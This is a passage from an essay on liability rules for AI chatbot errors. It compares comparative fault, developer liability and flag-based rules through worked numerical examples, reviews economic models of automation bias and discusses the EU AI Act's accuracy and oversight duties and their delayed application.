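If the doctor is liable, she checks whenever a check is worthwhile, because she bears the whole loss. But the developer then has no reason to improve the system, because the doctor can't see its true accuracy and so won't pay more for a better one.

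If the developer pays, it spends money on accuracy, but the doctor usually checks less. (A doctor who worries about her reputation may instead check too much, because she uses a system that she would otherwise have considered too unreliable to buy.)

Checking also weakens the developer's incentive to reduce hallucinations. In the paper's numerical example, the harm is 20, the risky treatment turns out badly 30% of the time, and a check exposes 80% of hallucinations. Reducing the hallucination rate by one percentage point saves a liable developer 0.03 per use if the doctor doesn't check, but only 0.006 if she does.

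The better rule therefore depends on how accurate the system already is. With the illustration's numbers, making the doctor liable works better when the system initially gives the right recommendation between about 57% and 83% of the time. Above 83%, further improvements to the system matter more than her checks, and making the developer liable works better.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule much like contributory negligence, under which the developer pays only if the doctor checked. This rule makes doctors check too often, sometimes only to shift liability to the developer. Once the system is good enough that doctors no longer check, the developer never pays and stops improving it. A court would also need proof that the doctor had checked, and sometimes that the check had found nothing wrong.

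The conflict between checking and accuracy disappears if buyers can see how accurate the system is. The developer can then charge for improvements, so making the doctor liable gives both of them the right incentives.

### Users who think the system is better than it is

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Oytana and Obidzinski, 2025) starts from a similar situation but assumes that users consider the system's accuracy when deciding how much to pay for it. If users judge that accuracy correctly, the best rule makes them pay for all the harm. A more accurate system then saves them money, so they pay more for it, and the developer profits from improving it.

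This result fails if users overestimate the system's accuracy. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, but its user believes it is right 99% of the time. She expects only a fifth of the errors that will occur, so she values any effort to prevent harm at a fifth of its true value. In the running example, a $20 check on a $1,000 decision is worth $50 to her, but she thinks it is worth $10, so she will skip it even if she has to bear the whole loss.

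The developer will also invest too little or too much in accuracy, depending on how large an improvement users perceive. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. If users think it has risen from 98% to 99%, they will pay for only a fifth of the improvement, and the developer will improve accuracy too little. If they think it has risen from 91% to 99%, they will pay for more improvement than they get, and the developer will spend too much on accuracy.

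Making the developer pay part of the damages can help, but it doesn't always. It gives the developer a direct reason to improve accuracy, but also a reason not to, because users take less care when the system improves and the developer now pays for some of the resulting harm. Oytana and Obidzinski therefore give a condition under which sharing damages works better, but no percentage that would suit every system.

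Both models mainly concern harm to third parties, like the father who took a painkiller on his daughter's advice. De Chiara and colleagues add that if the user suffers all the harm herself, denying her compensation has the same effect as making her liable. The complete bar would therefore give the woman on blood thinners a good reason to check, but the developer would have no reason to improve what she cannot see.

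In both models, the developer chooses one level of accuracy and one price, but not what to tell users about each answer. This omits the decision that matters most here, because an uncertainty signal affects both whether users check answers and how much they overestimate the system. Oytana and Obidzinski mention that a developer could educate its users, but they leave the question to future research. They think a monopolist would have no reason to educate users, though a competitor might want to correct people's opinion of a rival's product.

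### Four rules on the worked example

The worked example fills some of this gap. As before, with a disclaimer, users act on 450 errors. With flags, they act on 200, of which 100 are flagged and 100 are not. Every injured user sues and, in the first three rows, proves negligence.

| Rule | Bill with a disclaimer | Bill with flags | Saving from flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $180,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
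| No reduction for user fault | $450,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| User fault counts only if the answer carried a flag | $450,000 | $110,000 | $340,000 |
| Pure comparative fault, but a developer with good flags is not negligent | $180,000 | $0 | $180,000 |

If courts ignored user fault, the developer's saving would equal the harm that the flags prevent. The developer would then build the flags whenever they cost less than that harm, which is the right decision. But as with strict liability in Shavell's example, users would have no financial reason to take care. If they ignored every flag, they would act on all 500 errors, and the flags would prevent no harm and save the developer no money.

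The third rule keeps the user's incentive to check when checking is most useful. A user who ignores a flag bears 90% of an expected $400 loss, or $360, so a $20 check is well worth it. If there is no flag, the user bears none of the loss, and a check wouldn't have been worth $20 anyway.

De Chiara and colleagues' illustration offers some support for this split. The chatbot's flagged answers are right 60% of the time, and at that accuracy the illustration favors making the user liable. It favors making the developer liable at about 99%, the accuracy of the unflagged answers. This is only suggestive, because the illustration's numbers are arbitrary and its developer cannot flag answers.

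The third rule rewards flags too much. A developer could profitably spend up to $340,000 on flags that prevent $250,000 of harm, because $90,000 of its saving comes from moving losses onto users who ignored a flag. But this is probably a smaller problem than the shortage of lawsuits. Flags that cost $150,000 pay for themselves under the third rule only if at least about 44% of injured users sue successfully, compared with 60% under a rule with no reduction for user fault. Under pure comparative fault, they never pay for themselves.

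Under the fourth rule, a court could decide that a reasonable developer would have marked its doubtful answers. A developer that gave only a disclaimer would then be negligent, while good flags would protect it from liability. The flags would save the developer $180,000, enough to justify their $150,000 cost even under pure comparative fault, provided at least 83% of injured users sue. Courts could move toward this rule without new legislation. But it would not help in a state with a 50% cut-off, where a developer with only a disclaimer already pays nothing. Once the flags met the standard, users would also bear all $200,000 of the remaining losses, and the developer would have little reason to improve the flags further.

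### When every answer carries a flag

The third rule has a loophole. Suppose the developer puts the message "Check this answer with a pharmacist" on all 10,000 answers, and users treat it like any other disclaimer. They check one answer in ten and act on 450 errors. If the message counts as a flag, the developer pays only 10% of the $450,000 loss, or $45,000. That is $65,000 less than it would pay with honest flags, even though users suffer $250,000 more harm.

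An unflagged answer costs the developer about $11 on average. If the developer flags it and the user ignores the flag, the cost falls to about $1. The developer therefore has an incentive to flag every answer, even those that are almost certainly right and not worth the user's time to check.

If courts ignored user fault, flagging everything would not save the developer money, because it would owe the full $450,000. Pure comparative fault is an intermediate case, in which the developer would owe $45,000 if jurors took the message for a real flag and $180,000 if they recognized it as a disclaimer.

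A developer should be able to blame a user for ignoring a flag only if its flags have good resolution. It matters how resolution is measured. Suppose a developer flags 9,000 of its 10,000 answers, and these contain 495 of the 500 errors. Its flagged answers are wrong 5.5% of the time and its unflagged ones 0.5%, so it could truthfully tell a court that flagged answers are eleven times as likely to be wrong.

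But a user who sees one of these flags learns almost nothing, because 5% of all answers are wrong anyway. Resolution, a component of the Brier score, is about 0.0002 for these flags and 0.0136 for the original ones. A judge could more simply compare the error rate among flagged answers with the error rate among all answers, which are 40% and 5% for the original flags.

Under the third rule, a developer already pays in full for every unflagged error that injures someone, so the test doesn't need to penalize the developer for flagging too little.

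### Whether courts could apply such a test

A court would need a record of what the user saw, including any flag, and of which model version was used. The developer's logs should contain this. The court would also need test results for that version on similar questions, because nobody can judge a flag from one answer. The woman's wrong answer might have been one of the few that even an excellent signal misses.

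Gathering this evidence separately for each lawsuit would cost far too much when the loss is $1,000. Oytana and Obidzinski give further reasons to doubt that courts could enforce a minimum standard of accuracy. Developers know more than regulators about which improvements are feasible, they can't be sure how a court will apply a broadly worded standard, and courts can't easily tell how much a developer invested.

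A resolution test avoids the last difficulty because it measures results, not effort. Someone still has to choose the pass mark, which a legislature or regulator could do more easily than a jury. The legislature or regulator could then write it into a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets a published condition. An independent auditor would test the flags once for each subject, and courts would accept the result in every later case. Only a developer that passed could argue that a user was careless to ignore a flag.

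Testing the flagged answers would take much less work than testing the unflagged ones. If an auditor checked 30 flagged answers and found 12 wrong, the true error rate among flagged answers would probably be between about 23% and 59%, far above the overall rate of 5%.

The protection from passing the audit should not extend to injuries caused by unflagged answers, because the developer would otherwise have no reason to catch more errors than the audit requires. The protection should also lapse when the developer changes the model.

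Sarel warns in *Restraining ChatGPT* that when liability depends on regulatory duties, companies may over-comply to avoid being sued. With uncertainty signals, over-complying would mean flagging any answer that is even slightly doubtful. An audit that measures only how many errors are flagged would encourage this, so it must also measure how many correct answers are flagged.

Courts would also have to decide whether the user checked the flagged answer, which no audit can settle. A patient who says she rang a pharmacist may have a phone record, but someone who looked in a book will have no evidence. It would be fairer to make the developer prove that the user ignored the flag than to make injured users prove that they did not.

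### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates some of this directly rather than through lawsuits. Its accuracy rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to declare that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

But the article does not require a confidence score for each answer, so a provider could apparently comply by declaring a single figure, such as 95%, for the whole system. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) finds that even the duties on transparency and accuracy leave open questions, partly because the Act covers so many techniques and uses.

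A second duty concerns over-reliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or override it. The duty about interpretation comes closest to requiring an uncertainty signal, because people need some idea of how reliable an answer is to interpret it properly, but the article doesn't explicitly require one.

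Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the duty about automation bias will achieve much. The duty requires providers to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but a system's design and where people use it also cause the bias. The duty will also be hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to show that an overseer relied on the system too much, and for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been. A provider might try to comply by adding another disclaimer to the manual, telling overseers not to trust the system too much.

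None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

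Even then, the human oversight duties will probably not cover a woman who asks a general chatbot about a painkiller at home. They protect decisions by people whom an organization has assigned to supervise a system, and she is a private user. They are much more likely to cover a hospital's diagnostic tool.

The Act does contain something like a safe harbor. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, regulators presume a system complies if it follows the EU's official technical standards, known as harmonised standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

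Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to current research on automation bias. The standards could also require providers to test whether their confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Those tests would produce most of the evidence a court needs, although the presumption that comes from meeting the standards concerns compliance with the AI Act, not what an injured person can recover.

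### What higher liability could cost

Developers would pass much of the cost of any stricter rule on to their customers. If every injured user sued, a developer that flags uncertain answers would owe $20 per answer with no reduction for user fault, and $11 if fault reduced damages only on flagged answers. Users would get most of this back as compensation, after legal costs. But careful users would also help pay for careless ones. People who had ignored a flag would receive $10 of the $20 with no reduction, compared with $1 of the $11 under the flag-based rule.

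Higher prices may also stop some people from buying a useful product. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) gives an example in which a manufacturer can sell either a more autonomous driving system or a less autonomous one. A quarter of buyers don't realize that they will be inattentive, so they undervalue the system's help and won't pay a high price. One figure in the last column below, 5.5, is derived from the paper's numbers.

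| System | Profit if users pay for the harm | Profit if the manufacturer pays and sells to everyone | Profit if the manufacturer pays and sells only at the high price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less autonomous | 11 | −1 | 5.5 |
| More autonomous | 7 | 1 | 2 |

When the manufacturer sells to everyone, making it pay leads it to choose the more autonomous system, which has the lowest total cost to society. But on these figures it would earn most by selling the less autonomous system at a higher price and losing a quarter of its customers, so the rule would exclude some buyers without improving the product. A chatbot developer could respond in the same way, especially if it has few competitors.

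The developer could also stop answering difficult questions. Suppose again that it earns $1 per answer and one injured user in a hundred sues successfully. If damages are not reduced for user fault, each flagged answer costs the developer $1 on average, so it gains nothing by answering. If ignoring a flag counts against the user, the average cost falls to 10 cents and answering is still profitable. This is a considerable advantage of the flag-based rule, because a doubtful answer with an honest flag is often more useful than a refusal. The advantage shrinks as more users sue. If one injured user in ten sued successfully, even unflagged answers would cost $1.11 each on average, and the developer would have to raise its price or withdraw.

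A damages rule has little effect on a company that cannot pay. A developer with $100,000 in assets would go bankrupt under either of the stricter rules, with or without flags, so it would save nothing by building flags. De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that their results change if the developer or the user cannot pay, and that regulation in advance may then be necessary. Users may also be unable to pay. Obidzinski and Oytana describe earlier work by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, who found that consumers should pay for harm to others if they can afford it, and that the manufacturer should cover whatever they can't. Nguyen and colleagues' proposal for joint and several liability would have a similar effect in the father's case.

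A new liability rule might be unnecessary if buyers could see which signals work, as De Chiara and colleagues' result about visible accuracy implies. Hospitals and banks that test systems before buying them can nearly do this already. Publishing audited results for flagged and unflagged answers would help smaller buyers do it too, and would cost much less than litigation.

But buyers have to understand audit results as well as see them, and Oytana and Obidzinski's model shows what happens when they don't. Most people using a free chatbot will never read an audit, and a flag on the answer is probably the only reliability information they will see. Publishing audits is therefore a better substitute for liability when the customer is a hospital than when the customer is a patient at home.
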